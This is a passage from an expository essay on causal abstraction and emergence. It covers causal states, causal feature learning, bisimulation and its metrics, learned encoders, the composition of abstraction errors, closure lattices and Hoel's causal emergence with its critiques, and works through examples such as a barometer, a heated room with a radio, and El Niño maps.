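Minimality holds for predicting futures of every length. A learner that needs to predict only the next few symbols can sometimes merge more states without loss. The proofs also assume that the learner knows the exact probability of every sequence and that these probabilities do not change over time. The learner does not intervene on the process, and Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge that they use "causal" in the weakest sense available, in which one kind of event regularly follows another.

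### Reading a barometer and moving its needle

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) starts from the same mathematics but separates prediction from intervention. The paper's example is a barometer, which predicts the weather very well, although moving its needle does not change the weather. The paper's method, causal feature learning, merges states that have the same effect when somebody brings them about. This is the method used to form macro-variables in the thermostat example.

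Suppose a gardener looks at a barometer and a sprinkler each morning and wants to know whether the lawn will be wet by noon. Air pressure is low on half of all days, the barometer always reads it correctly, and low pressure makes rain more likely. The probabilities of a wet lawn might be these:

| Scene | If the gardener only observes it | If the gardener arranges it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Needle low, sprinkler on | 0.95 | 0.80 |
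| Needle high, sprinkler on | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Needle low, sprinkler off | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Needle high, sprinkler off | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The numbers for arranged scenes are averages. If the gardener pushes the needle with a finger, the pressure is still low half the time, so the chance of a wet lawn with the sprinkler on is (0.95 + 0.65)/2 = 0.80 wherever the needle points. Grouping by prediction keeps all four scenes separate, while grouping by intervention leaves two groups, "sprinkler on" and "sprinkler off".

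The groups depend on the effect as well as on the scenes. Seeing a low needle may well cause somebody to pack an umbrella. For that effect, the needle's position matters, but the sprinkler's probably doesn't.

In this example, every boundary in the causal grouping is also a boundary in the predictive one. The causal coarsening theorem of Chalupka and colleagues shows that this holds for almost all settings of the probabilities in their model. In those settings, two states that give the same prediction of the effect also have the same causal influence on it. The predictive grouping may also have extra boundaries, such as the one between low and high needles. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* extends the result from groupings of causes to groupings of effects.

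A learner can therefore avoid many experiments by first sorting states into predictive groups through observation, then experimenting on one member of each group and merging the groups with equal effects. The gardener needs four experiments, even if there are thousands of distinguishable views of the garden. Chalupka and colleagues tried this strategy on black-and-white images in which a horizontal bar affected a simulated behaviour, while a vertical bar only shared a hidden cause with the behaviour. They trained a neural network on the resulting labels and used it to alter images to try to switch the behaviour on or off. Almost 40% of the alterations failed at first. After twenty rounds of testing the altered images and retraining on the results, about 6% failed, and the network had learned not to alter the vertical bar.

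The theorem's "almost all" allows exceptions. Suppose the second scene's observed probability were 0.70 instead of 0.65. The scenes "needle high, sprinkler on" and "needle low, sprinkler off" would then predict a wet lawn equally well, so predictive grouping would merge them, although switching on the sprinkler still makes a wet lawn much likelier. This exception requires an exact tie, which any small change in one of the probabilities would break. Such ties have measure zero, so they have probability zero if the probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous range. But the theorem offers less assurance to a learner with limited data than to one that knows the exact probabilities. After a few hundred mornings, a learner cannot tell 0.70 from 0.69, so it would treat a near-tie as a tie, run one experiment for both scenes and get one of them wrong.

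### El Niño from maps of wind and water

The El Niño model that Beckers and colleagues used to illustrate approximate abstraction came from a larger test of this method. During an El Niño, the winds that normally push warm surface water westwards across the equatorial Pacific weaken, and the sea off South America becomes unusually warm. La Niña is the opposite condition. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a program could find these categories without labels showing when they had occurred. The data consisted of 13,140 maps of east–west wind from 1979 to 2014 and the matching maps of sea surface temperature. Each map was a running weekly average on a grid of 9 by 55 points.

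The program first trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions. It then estimated how common each kind of temperature map was under each group of winds, and grouped temperature maps that were similarly common under each group of winds. The researchers had asked for four states of each variable. Two of the four temperature states looked like El Niño and La Niña. Climate scientists commonly define El Niño by a temperature at least 0.5°C above normal in one region of the Pacific, and about 75% of the maps in the El Niño state met that threshold. About 85% of the maps in the La Niña state met the corresponding threshold for La Niña. The El Niño state occurred only when winds near the equator were unusually westerly, and in about a quarter of those cases.

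Two comparisons suggest that the method detected El Niño and La Niña through the link between wind and water temperature. An ordinary clustering program, which groups maps that look alike, never detected either one more precisely than this method did, even with sixteen clusters. And when the researchers shuffled the dates, pairing each wind map with a random temperature map, the wind variable effectively had only one state and El Niño was no longer detected.

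The researchers helped the program by choosing the region, the two quantities and the direction from wind to water. They also chose the number of states, though this mattered less, because with more than four the program mostly subdivided the El Niño and La Niña states it had already found. A more serious limitation is that nobody can intervene on the Pacific winds, so all the data came from observation and the program merged maps by prediction. The coarsening theorem does not yet cover systems with feedback, such as this one, in which sea temperature also affects the wind. Chalupka and colleagues propose running the missing experiments in climate simulations. The study shows that a program can recover a scientific category from raw measurements, but without such experiments it is unclear whether the category is causal.

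### Merging by rewards and actions

An agent has a narrower interest in the world than a forecaster, because it can ignore anything that never affects its rewards. Bisimulation builds this interest into the rule. In a Markov decision process, a grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group meet two conditions for every action a:

- The rewards are equal: R(s, a) = R(t, a).
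- For every group C, the total probability of moving into C is equal: P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a).

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1960 on "lumpable" Markov chains, whose states can be merged so that the result is still a Markov chain. The definition also amounts to the two-route test of a faithful abstraction, with the agent's actions as the only allowed interventions.

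For example, a room may be cold or warm, and its radio may be on or off. An agent can heat the room or wait. Heating makes the room warm at the next step with probability 0.9, whatever its current state. If the agent waits, a cold room stays cold, and a warm room stays warm with probability 0.5. The agent cannot control the radio, which keeps its setting from one step to the next with probability 0.8. The reward is 1 in a warm room and 0 in a cold one.

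The two cold states have equal rewards. If the agent heats the cold room while the radio is on, the next state is "warm, radio on" with probability 0.72 and "warm, radio off" with probability 0.18. If the radio is off, these two numbers swap. Either way, the total probability of reaching the "warm" group is 0.90. The totals also match when the agent waits, and the two warm states match in the same way, so the four states can be merged into two, "cold" and "warm".

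If the reward changes so that the agent earns 1 whenever the radio is on, regardless of temperature, the groups become "radio on" and "radio off", each with a cold and a warm state. The room hasn't changed, but no two states that were grouped together before are still together. If the agent earns a reward only when the room is warm and the radio is on, all four states have to stay separate.

Two states can't be merged just because they give equal rewards now. The second condition keeps apart states with different prospects, such as the two rooms at 18 degrees, one with a hot radiator and the other with a cold one. This condition lets an agent plan with the groups instead of the original states without losing anything.

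Agents rarely see the full state, so recent work applies the rule to histories of observations and actions. This leads to a third conclusion about the barometer. Suppose an agent earns a reward for drying laundry outdoors and can see the barometer but not measure the pressure. A low needle predicts that laundry hung outside will get wet, so histories that end with a low needle belong in a different group from those that end with a high one. But if the agent pushes the needle down, the history includes the push, and the new reading gives no information about the weather. An agent that could measure the pressure could ignore the needle.

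| Rule | Two states merge if they agree on | The barometer needle |
|---|---|---|
| Causal states | the probability of every future sequence | stays, because it predicts rain |
| Causal feature learning | the probability of a chosen effect after someone brings either state about | drops out, if the effect is a wet lawn |
| Bisimulation | the reward and the probability of reaching each group, for every action | stays only while the pressure is hidden |

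The proposal about concepts needs something from each row. A concept that supports causal reasoning must still hold under intervention, which favours causal feature learning. Bisimulation is less suitable because a concept that people can reuse in new tasks should not depend on one reward. Causal states don't depend on a reward, but they retain every predictable detail. If a film were playing in the room, a learner would have to remember the current scene because it predicts the next one.

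### A difference of one part in a thousand

All three rules require exact equality, but real probabilities are almost never exactly equal, and a difference of 0.001 can undo a whole grouping. For example, if the heater warms the room with probability 0.901 when the radio is on and 0.900 when it is off, the two cold states no longer match, so they split. A warm room with the radio on is more likely to turn into a cold room with the radio on than into one with the radio off, and the reverse is true for a warm room with the radio off. This made no difference while the cold states were a single group, but now it causes the warm states to split as well.

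Causal states are equally fragile. If the source of 0s and 1s produced a 0 with probability 0.501 after two 1s and 0.500 after a single 1, state A would have to split. Chalupka and colleagues concede that, in general, the conditions for useful macro-variables to exist are a measure-zero event if taken strictly, so scientists who use macro-variables must be assuming that the conditions hold approximately.

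One remedy is to measure how far apart two states are instead of asking whether they are equal. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, extend a distance that they had earlier defined for finite processes. In a simple form, it is:

d(s, t) = the largest value, over all actions a, of |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ·W

Here γ is the discount factor, and W is the smallest total movement of probability that turns the probabilities of the next states after s into those after t, where each amount moved is multiplied by the distance between the two states it moves between. The definition is recursive, so one can compute the distances by starting them all at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until they converge. Bisimilar states have a distance of 0. With the slightly better heater and a discount factor of 0.9, the two cold states are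 about 0.002 apart, while a cold and a warm state are about 1.8 apart. An agent that merged the two cold states would lose almost no value. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) notes that such distances come with bounds on how much value an agent can lose.

The drawback is that the process alone no longer determines the groups. State s may be close to t, and t close to u, while s and u are too far apart to merge. Somebody has to choose a cutoff and decide where t belongs. *Optimal Causal Inference* similarly relaxes causal states, by balancing the memory a model uses against how much it predicts. For the source with no two 0s in a row, the method recovers the two true states. For a process that repeats every four steps, it can also produce a two-state model, though an exact model needs four states. The user again has to decide how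 much prediction to give up.

### Encoders that learn what to drop

Computing distances between all pairs of states is infeasible when each state is a camera image. Researchers therefore train an encoder, a neural network that turns a history of images and actions into a short vector, and try to make it discard the same differences as bisimulation. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version, VIBES, in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Many world models learn by reconstructing the image, and this training favors recording the leaves on roadside trees as accurately as the traffic lights. VIBES is trained to predict only the reward and its own next vector.

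An encoder trained on this goal alone could drop too much information and still produce vectors that are easy to predict. A second network, which predicts the next vector from the complete history, prevents some of this. If it predicts better than the model that receives only the current vector, the encoder has dropped useful information, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. The requirement to predict rewards prevents the encoder from dropping everything. The encoder could still keep too much, since a vector containing the full history would meet both requirements. To prevent this, Freed and colleagues use a bottleneck, a fixed amount of noise that limits how much information the vector can carry. They prove that a perfect solution, where one exists, is a bisimulation, and that their noisy encoder can only approach one.

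VIBES scored an average of 701 out of 1,000 on six simulated control tasks in which videos play behind the robot, its colours change and the camera moves. DreamerV3, a world model that reconstructs images, scored 277, and DBC, an older method based on bisimulation distances, scored 68. HRSSM, another bisimulation method, scored 599, so the comparison with DBC exaggerates the advantage of VIBES over this kind of method. VIBES still scored 606 without its second network, but only 417 when image reconstruction replaced the new objective. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from not reconstructing images, and a smaller part from the check for missing information.

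The vectors are better evidence of merging than the scores. In a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of a photographed room, Freed and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of each vector. The share of neighbours that came from the same room as the original image was 41% with DreamerV3 and 8% with VIBES, compared with about 1% for an encoder that ignored the room completely. In another task, where an arm reaches for a target, the VIBES encoder gave similar vectors to scenes that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target together, although nobody had programmed it to. This merge is right because the same movements solve the task in all of these scenes.

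VIBES learns from a single reward, so it has the same weakness as the example of the room with the radio. Freed and colleagues state that the encoder has to relearn its representation when the reward changes, because information that is useless for one task may be essential for another.

### Longer skills, coarser states

An agent can sometimes ignore more if it plans in larger steps. A driver who plans each turn has to keep track of the lane, while one who plans only to "drive to the shop" needs just a rough location, because the skill of driving keeps the car in its lane. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) uses this example to motivate a bisimulation over options. Two states may merge if the same options are available in both, and if each option yields the same expected reward while it runs and the same discounted probability of ending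 in each group of merged states.

Any grouping of states that is valid for a set of options is provably also valid for chains of those options. The coarsest valid grouping for the chains is therefore at least as coarse as the one for the original options, and it can be coarser. Suppose a pump runs every other minute and costs $1 for each minute it runs. An agent that plans minute by minute has to distinguish the state where the pump is about to run from the state where it is about to rest. An agent that plans in two-minute blocks pays $1 per block from either state, so it can merge the two if it ignores discounting.

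Huang and colleagues looked for the effect in a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze. They trained models with skills of 5 to 20 steps and used noise to limit how much information the planner's state could hold. With plenty of information, all the models planned about equally well. As the limit tightened, the models with the shortest skills failed first. With 20-step skills, a separate network could recover 98% of the variation in the robot's position from a state carrying 56 bits. With 5-step skills, it could recover only 90% from a state carrying 121 bits, because that state used more of its capacity for joint angles and velocities. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, since the long skills didn't have to be chains of the short ones, but the results go in the direction it predicts.

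Huang and colleagues also reduced the dependence on a single reward in their experiments on a wider set of goal-reaching tasks. The part of the model that predicts rewards receives the goal as an input, but the encoder does not, so the encoder must use one grouping of states that keeps every distinction required by any goal in the training data. In the room with the radio, an agent whose goal is sometimes warmth and sometimes music would need all four states.

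## Building levels on levels, and whether one level is best

The argument's third premise is that a learner that has found a faithful coarse model can treat it as a new detailed model and coarsen it again. Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem on chains of exact transformations shows that this works for exact maps.

### Faithful maps of faithful maps

Suppose one map, τ₁, turns the positions and velocities of all the molecules in a house into a temperature for each room, and another map, τ₂, turns the room temperatures into an average for the house. Each map comes with a translation of interventions, ω₁ or ω₂. If τ₁ is faithful, then carrying out an intervention i on the molecules and summarizing gives the same probabilities as carrying out ω₁(i) on the room temperatures. Applying τ₂ to both sides keeps them equal. If τ₂ is faithful too, the right-hand side equals the result of carrying out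 ω₂(ω₁(i)) on the house temperature:

τ₂τ₁ applied to P(molecules | do(i)) = τ₂ applied to P(rooms | do(ω₁(i))) = P(house | do(ω₂(ω₁(i))))

The two ends of this line are the two routes in the test for a direct map from molecules to house, so that map is also faithful.

But two steps can be combined only for interventions that both steps cover. Suppose the step from rooms to house is faithful only when somebody heats every room by the same amount. Then the direct map from molecules to house covers only the molecular interventions that heat every room equally. Adding more exact levels can therefore leave fewer and fewer interventions covered.

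### How errors accumulate

Most useful maps are only approximate, so a learner also needs to know whether small errors at each step guarantee a small error overall. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that this depends on how one measures error.

In one example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature, which ranges from 1 to 100. Each air conditioner has 100 settings, chosen at random. Unless the first is on setting 100, the temperature is nearly always 1. Higher temperatures are fairly common when both are on setting 100. A modeller simplifies this system twice, first removing the influence of the second air conditioner and then that of the first.

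Rischel and Weichwald compare what the models predict if somebody sets both machines to 100. They first use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together, well above the sum of 0.61. The original model gives a 39% probability of a temperature above 1, while the final model gives about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but the probabilities it defines give about 1%.) For other systems, the combined divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence at each step is tiny.

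The divergences of successive simplifications don't add up to the divergence from the original model, because each step weights outcomes by their probability under the previous model. The first simplification makes high temperatures less likely, so the second can make them almost impossible with only a small divergence at that step. The divergence from the original model is large because high temperatures are common there.

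The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids this problem. If a fair coin decides which of two models generates an outcome, the distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the coin, so it lies between 0 and 1. The two simplifications have errors of 0.20 and 0.22 under this measure, and together they have an error of 0.37. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the error of a chain never exceeds the sum of the errors of its steps.

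A learner can therefore check each new level against the level directly below it, even after discarding the details further down. But the guarantee weakens with each added level. After twenty steps with an error of 0.05 each, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, and rules nothing out. The real error may be much smaller, but the learner would have to go back to the detailed model or the data to find out.

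According to Rischel and Weichwald, errors measured in natural units, such as degrees, also add up safely as long as no map moves close values further apart. A thermostat's two-valued variable breaks this condition, because 19.99 and 20.01 degrees are almost the same temperature but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. When categories have sharp boundaries like this, a tiny error at one level can put a value in the wrong category at the next.

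### When the model keeps growing

Merging states is only one way to move up a level. Crutchfield (1994), in *The Calculi of Emergence*, describes a learner that changes the kind of model it uses. His question is how scientists, or animals adapting to their surroundings, ever discover anything new if they can describe the world only in terms they already have. His answer, hierarchical epsilon-machine reconstruction, has four steps:

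1. Fit a model from the simplest available class.
2. Check whether the model keeps growing as the data increase.
3. If it does, look for a regularity in the way it grows.
4. Move to a richer class of models, in which a finite model can express that regularity.

Crutchfield's main example is the logistic map, a one-line equation that produces each number from the one before:

next x = r · x · (1 − x)

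When r is small, x settles on a single value. As r rises, x alternates between two values, then cycles through four, then eight. The doublings come closer and closer together until, near r = 3.57, the length of the cycle becomes infinite and chaos begins. An observer who writes 1 when x is above one half and 0 when it is below gets a sequence that can begin 1011101010111011.

The learner first arranges the recurring subsequences in a tree, then groups the points of the tree into causal states. Together these states form a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states. A cycle of length four needs four states. At the onset of chaos, however, Crutchfield found that the number of states grows without bound as the learner examines longer sequences, so each machine it builds is too small for the next batch of data.

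Yet the growth is orderly. Many of the states form chains without any branches, so Crutchfield replaces each chain with the string of symbols it produces. The strings follow a simple rule: at each step, the new A is BB and the new B is BA. If A starts as 0 and B as 1, the rule gives:

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 1010 | 1011 |
| 3 | 10111011 | 10111010 |

At every step, A is B with its last digit flipped. A small machine with two registers that hold strings of any length can apply this rule forever, so a finite model replaces the endless list of states. Merging states could not have produced this model, because a finite automaton cannot store a string that keeps getting longer.

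Crutchfield's second example is a random source with only two hidden states. Describing it takes infinitely many causal states, because the observer sees its output and not the hidden states. At the next level up, one state and a counter are enough.

Growth in model size is a good sign that the current class of models is wrong, but it doesn't show which class to try next. Crutchfield gives another finite model for the sequence at the onset of chaos, a type of stack machine that produces one symbol at a time. A learner with limited data also can't be sure that the growth will continue, since a source with 1,000 states looks much like one with infinitely many until the sequences are long enough. In Crutchfield's account, the learner moves up a level because it runs out of memory for large models, which are often collections of special cases, and it wouldn't need the new level if its memory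 were unlimited.

### Levels that run on their own

Limited memory explains why a learner would want a higher level, but such a level must also exist in the world. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for natural processes that, like computer programs, are independent of lower-level details. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on what individual electrons are doing in the transistors.

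Rosas and colleagues describe two machines for a coarse process Z computed from a detailed process X. The ε-machine (epsilon-machine) is built from Z's own causal states. The υ-machine (upsilon-machine) also predicts Z's future, but its states are groups of histories of X. It therefore keeps every detail of X that helps predict Z's future, including any that an observer of Z alone would miss.

Comparing these machines leads to three kinds of closure:

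- **Informational closure:** the past of Z predicts the future of Z as well as the past of X does.
- **Causal closure:** the ε-machine and the υ-machine of Z are equivalent, with their states matching one to one.
- **Computational closure:** merging states in the ε-machine of X yields the ε-machine of Z.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, even though informational closure compares only amounts of information. If Z is computed from the present state of X alone, either one also implies computational closure. A computationally closed process need not be causally closed, because it can be so coarse that it omits details that still affect its future. Computational closure may also hold only once X has settled into its long-run behaviour, whereas causal closure holds from any starting point.

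One case study is a walker on a network of tightly linked communities. Suppose there are two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, and every node is linked to every other. A link within a community is 70 times as strong as a link between communities, and the walker chooses among links in proportion to their strength. A node in a community of 10 has nine strong links, with a total strength of 630, and 70 weak ones, with a total of 70, so the walker has a 10% chance of leaving the community on its next move. This chance is the same from all 10 nodes, so an observer who knows the community can't better predict whether the walker will leave by also knowing the node.

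The communities can be merged again by size. A walker that leaves a community of 10 is equally likely to land on any of the 70 nodes outside, of which 10 are in the other small community and 60 are in large ones. From either small community, the chance of moving to a large one is therefore 0.1 × 60/70, or about 8.6%, per move. From any large community, the chance of moving to a small one is about 1.4%. The network thus has closed levels with 80, five and two states. Merging one small community with one large one wouldn't give a closed level, because the chance of leaving the merged group would depend on which of the two communities the walker was in.

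The closed levels of a process form a lattice, an ordering in which some levels are coarser than others but many pairs are not comparable. In the room with the radio, if nobody touches the heater, the temperature and the radio setting each follow their own rules. Both are closed levels, but neither is coarser than the other. A learner that moved up through the levels in a single sequence would have to leave one of them out or combine them.

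Closure alone is a poor guide to which levels are interesting. Noise independent of the rest of the system is causally closed, since nothing in the detailed past helps to predict it. Two exact copies of a process count as two closed levels. Rosas and colleagues therefore prefer a second lattice, of the closed levels' ε-machines. In this lattice, noise has the same one-state machine as a constant, and the two copies have the same machine. Both lattices require exact closure, and claims about interventions based on them hold only if X includes everything relevant.

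Later work connects levels with symmetry. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) notes that every grouping of a finite set of states comes from some group of rearrangements, by merging the states that the rearrangements swap with each other. In the network, swapping two nodes of the same community leaves the walker's probabilities unchanged, and so does swapping two entire communities of equal size. Those swaps produce the levels with five and two states. Swapping a node from a small community with one from a large community also defines a grouping, but it changes the probabilities. To find closed levels this way, a learner has to find the rearrangements that leave the dynamics unchanged.

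### Factoring out what variables share

In the blog post *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, Ruthenis looks for the most compact way to describe a set of variables without losing information. The method moves information that several variables share into a new variable, then does the same to the new variables.

Suppose three rooms each have a log of yes-or-no facts, all independent and equally likely to be true or false. Every log records whether it is freezing outside and one fact specific to its room, such as whether the window is open. The logs for rooms 1 and 2 also record whether their shared boiler is on. The logs contain 3, 3 and 2 bits, a total of 8. Recording the weather and the boiler's state only once each reduces the total to 5 bits, in a hierarchy with the weather at the top, the boiler below it and the room-specific facts at the bottom.

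To do this in general, Ruthenis considers every subset of the variables and creates a new variable for the information that all its members share. Ruthenis then removes from each new variable any information that a larger subset also shares, and deletes the new variables that have nothing left. Following this procedure literally is impractical, because even 100 variables have about 10³⁰ subsets.

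The resulting hierarchy has more layers in some places than in others, which Ruthenis calls "uneven stacking". Rooms 1 and 2 have three layers, and room 3 has only two. Similarly, Earth has cells, organisms and societies, while Mars has none of these levels. A learner therefore can't reach the next level everywhere at once by tolerating a little more error across the whole model. Branches can also overlap. In Ruthenis's example of a toy shop, a LEGO car is both a toy car and a construction toy, which are both kinds of toy.

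Each factor is only part of a concept. The factor for "toy" contains just what "toy" adds to "product", and it may mean nothing alone. To recover the concept of a toy, the learner has to combine this factor with everything above it.

A harder problem is information that exists only in combinations of variables, called synergistic information. When two fair coins are flipped, neither coin alone gives any information about whether they match, but together they determine the answer. Since the coins share no information, factoring moves nothing upwards. One can add "match" as a third variable, but then three bits describe a system that has only two. Ruthenis has no settled solution to this double counting.

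This gap matters because many concepts depend on combinations. No single atom of a dog carries the information that it belongs to a dog. Rosas and colleagues give a clearer example, a ring of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each cell affects three cells at the next step, so an odd number of 1s stays odd and an even number stays even. Whether the number is odd or even is therefore a closed level. But if all arrangements of 0s and 1s are equally likely, someone who sees every cell except one still doesn't know whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A learner that looked only for information shared among the cells would miss this level.

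Ruthenis tentatively answers that such information describes the law of the whole system, not its separate variables. Once a learner has inferred the laws of many systems, it can treat those laws as new data and factor out what they share. For instance, it might compare the laws of a thermostat, a cruise control and a warm-blooded animal and find that all three cancel disturbances. This would take the learner from grouping states to grouping whole cases into kinds, which the other methods here don't attempt. It might also remove the double counting, if the law is part of what the learner has to describe. Ruthenis warns that this argument is new and may be flawed.

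A related technique, partial information decomposition, splits information into shared, unique and synergistic amounts that add up to the total. However, it gives only the amounts, not the variables themselves, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure information shared among many variables.

Ruthenis's method also uses only observations. Given readings from Kennaway's simulated thermostat, it would therefore put heating and weather under a common variable and leave the room temperature on its own.

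### A score for levels

If a system has several closed levels, a learner may want to know which is best. In 2013, Erik Hoel and two colleagues proposed a score for this called effective information. Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) argues that a coarse model can be more informative about causes than the complete detailed model. He calls this causal emergence.

Effective information is the number of bits by which knowing a system's current state reduces your uncertainty about its next state, when you set the current state by choosing among all possible states with equal probability.

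Hoel's simplest example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to one of those seven at random. The eighth state always leads back to itself. If the system is set to each state with equal probability, all eight next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Knowing that the system started in a particular one of the first seven states leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that it started in the eighth leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the effective information is 3 − 2.46 ≈ 0.54 bits.

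Merging the first seven states gives two groups, each of which always leads to itself. Choosing the current group with equal probability gives 1 bit of uncertainty about the next group, and knowing which group was chosen removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is higher than in the detailed model.

The whole gain comes from a change in the experiment. You set the eighth state one time in eight in the detailed model, but half the time in the coarse model. If you kept the original proportions of 7/8 and 1/8 for the two groups, the coarse model would also score 0.54 bits. If you set the eighth state half the time in the detailed model, it too would score 1 bit. Under the same experiment, merging states can never increase the information, because anyone with the detailed results can compute the coarse ones. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*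 (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) reports gains at the coarse level for many other measures of causal strength. The only exception was effective information under the observed frequencies of the states.

Hoel defends the change by comparing a system to a noisy communication channel. The sender can transmit more by favouring symbols that are easy to tell apart. The channel's capacity is the most that any mix of symbols can transmit. Coarse interventions similarly favour states with distinct effects. In the eight-state system, the coarse model reaches the capacity of 1 bit.

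### Objections from mixed effects and longer steps

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) reply that a channel's capacity describes what a sender could achieve with the best choice of symbols. Whether anything in nature sets the eighth state half the time is an empirical question. In their view, Hoel's theory identifies potential rather than actual emergence.

They also show that the score can recommend merging states with different effects. In one of their examples, a system has three states with these probabilities:

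| Present state | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The detailed model has 0.6787 bits of effective information. Merging states 1 and 2 raises this to 0.6788 bits, so the coarse model scores higher. But it gives a 0.15 chance of moving from the merged state to state 3, which is the average of the two states' chances, 0.2 and 0.1, and is wrong for both. The merger fails the two-route test, as total cholesterol does, because the result of "setting" the merged state depends on which of the two states is set.

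Eberhardt and Lee's other main example varies the time step. From state 1 the system moves to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. From state 2 the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and from state 3 they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Over one time step, merging states 1 and 2 gives the highest effective information. Over two steps, the detailed model scores 0.0524 bits and the merged one 0.0488, so keeping all three states is best by this measure. They object that a theory of levels shouldn't depend on how often someone measures the system.

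This example is more damaging than it first appears, because merging states 1 and 2 is perfectly faithful over both periods. Both states lead to state 3 with probability 0.5 after one step and 0.25 after two, and only the recommendation based on the score changes.

### Giving credit to several levels

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revises the theory in response to such criticism. The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1, and in practice it runs from 0 to 1. Determinism is high when each state has a nearly certain successor, and specificity is high when different states have different successors. The score equals effective information divided by log₂ of the number of states. In the eight-state example, the detailed model scores 0.54/3 ≈ 0.18 and the coarse model scores 1.

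One reason for the revision is that effective information misses some obvious groupings. Suppose eight states form two sets of four, and the system moves at random within whichever set it is in. Effective information is 1 bit both for the eight separate states and after merging each set into a single state, while the new score rises from 1/3 to 1.

Hoel replies to the objection about equal probabilities that he still recommends them but no longer needs them, because coarse models can now score higher even when both levels use the observed frequencies. This also holds in the eight-state example, where the coarse model scores 0.54 and the detailed one 0.18 with the original proportions of 7/8 and 1/8. But both models have 0.54 bits of information, and the coarse score is higher only because that amount is divided by 1 bit instead of 3. The new score therefore measures how reliable and distinct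 the causal links are for a model of that size. That is a reasonable thing to want from a summary, but a higher score doesn't mean that the summary contains more causal information than the details.

The revised score gives mixed results on Eberhardt and Lee's examples. In the example about time, merging now scores higher over both one step (0.31 against 0.18) and two (0.049 against 0.033). In the example with mixed effects, however, the bad merger scores much higher than the detailed model, at 0.68 against 0.43. As a separate safeguard, Hoel simulates random walkers at both levels for five steps and discards any coarse model whose predictions differ from the detailed model's, which would exclude this merger.

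Hoel also no longer holds that a single level is best. In a blog post, *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, he writes that this part of the original theory had bothered him, since one can describe a computer by its logic gates, its machine code or its operating system. In the new theory, he follows a path from the detailed model through coarser and coarser ones, and scores each level by how much it improves on the level before.

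Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the method from one path to every possible grouping. A level gets credit only for how much it improves on the best finer grouping beneath it. One of their systems has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two end states. Of the 52 possible groupings, only five, including the detailed model, get any credit. The largest share goes to the natural division into source, cycle and end states. In other systems, most of the credit goes to levels near the bottom or the top, and Jansma and Hoel can design a system in which only one coarse level gets any.

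They write that the new theory overcomes earlier mathematical criticisms. But they no longer discard coarse models with inconsistent predictions, because they found that checking for consistency didn't significantly change their results, though they don't show this comparison. Without that check, the merger with mixed effects would again count as an emergent level. The method also needs the exact transition probabilities from the start. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the largest systems in the paper have 40 states. A learner that had to discover both the probabilities and the levels would have a much harder task.

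### Best for what

Rosas's closure test identifies levels that can run on their own, but a level that merges every state into one also passes, and Hoel rightly points out that such a level contributes nothing. Hoel's approach of scoring levels can reject this trivial level but may score an unfaithful one highly. Using closure to select the candidates and a score to rank them would avoid both problems, and Hoel's 2025 paper does roughly this.

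The ranking of levels still depends on the score. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) argues that, when parts of a system interact locally, effective information per block peaks at an intermediate scale. That would favour middle levels in general, but the result again assumes that somebody sets each coarse state with equal probability. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) define emergence as an improvement in a chosen property under a chosen coarse-graining, and point out that different measures can rank the same system's levels differently. They coarsen two networks of 450 nodes into nine communities each, which makes one network more densely connected, more clustered and more efficient to cross, but makes the other worse on all three measures. Even when the property and constraints are fixed, two coarse-grainings may tie for best.

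Eberhardt and Lee suggest starting from the effect one wants to explain, as causal feature learning does. Predicting exactly where a football will hit the goal requires a very precise description of the kick, while a goalkeeper who only has to decide whether to dive left or right can use a much coarser one. A learner interested in both fine and coarse effects will therefore end up with several levels. This approach needs no assumption about how often anyone intervenes, but the learner must already have some effects to explain, which the goalkeeper gets from the game.

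## Symbols defined by what an agent can do

An agent's own actions produce plenty of effects for it to explain. It can keep the distinctions that affect what it can do next and ignore the rest. Its coarse variables would then follow from its abilities, which would support the argument's fourth premise, that a learner can find such variables without anyone supplying them.

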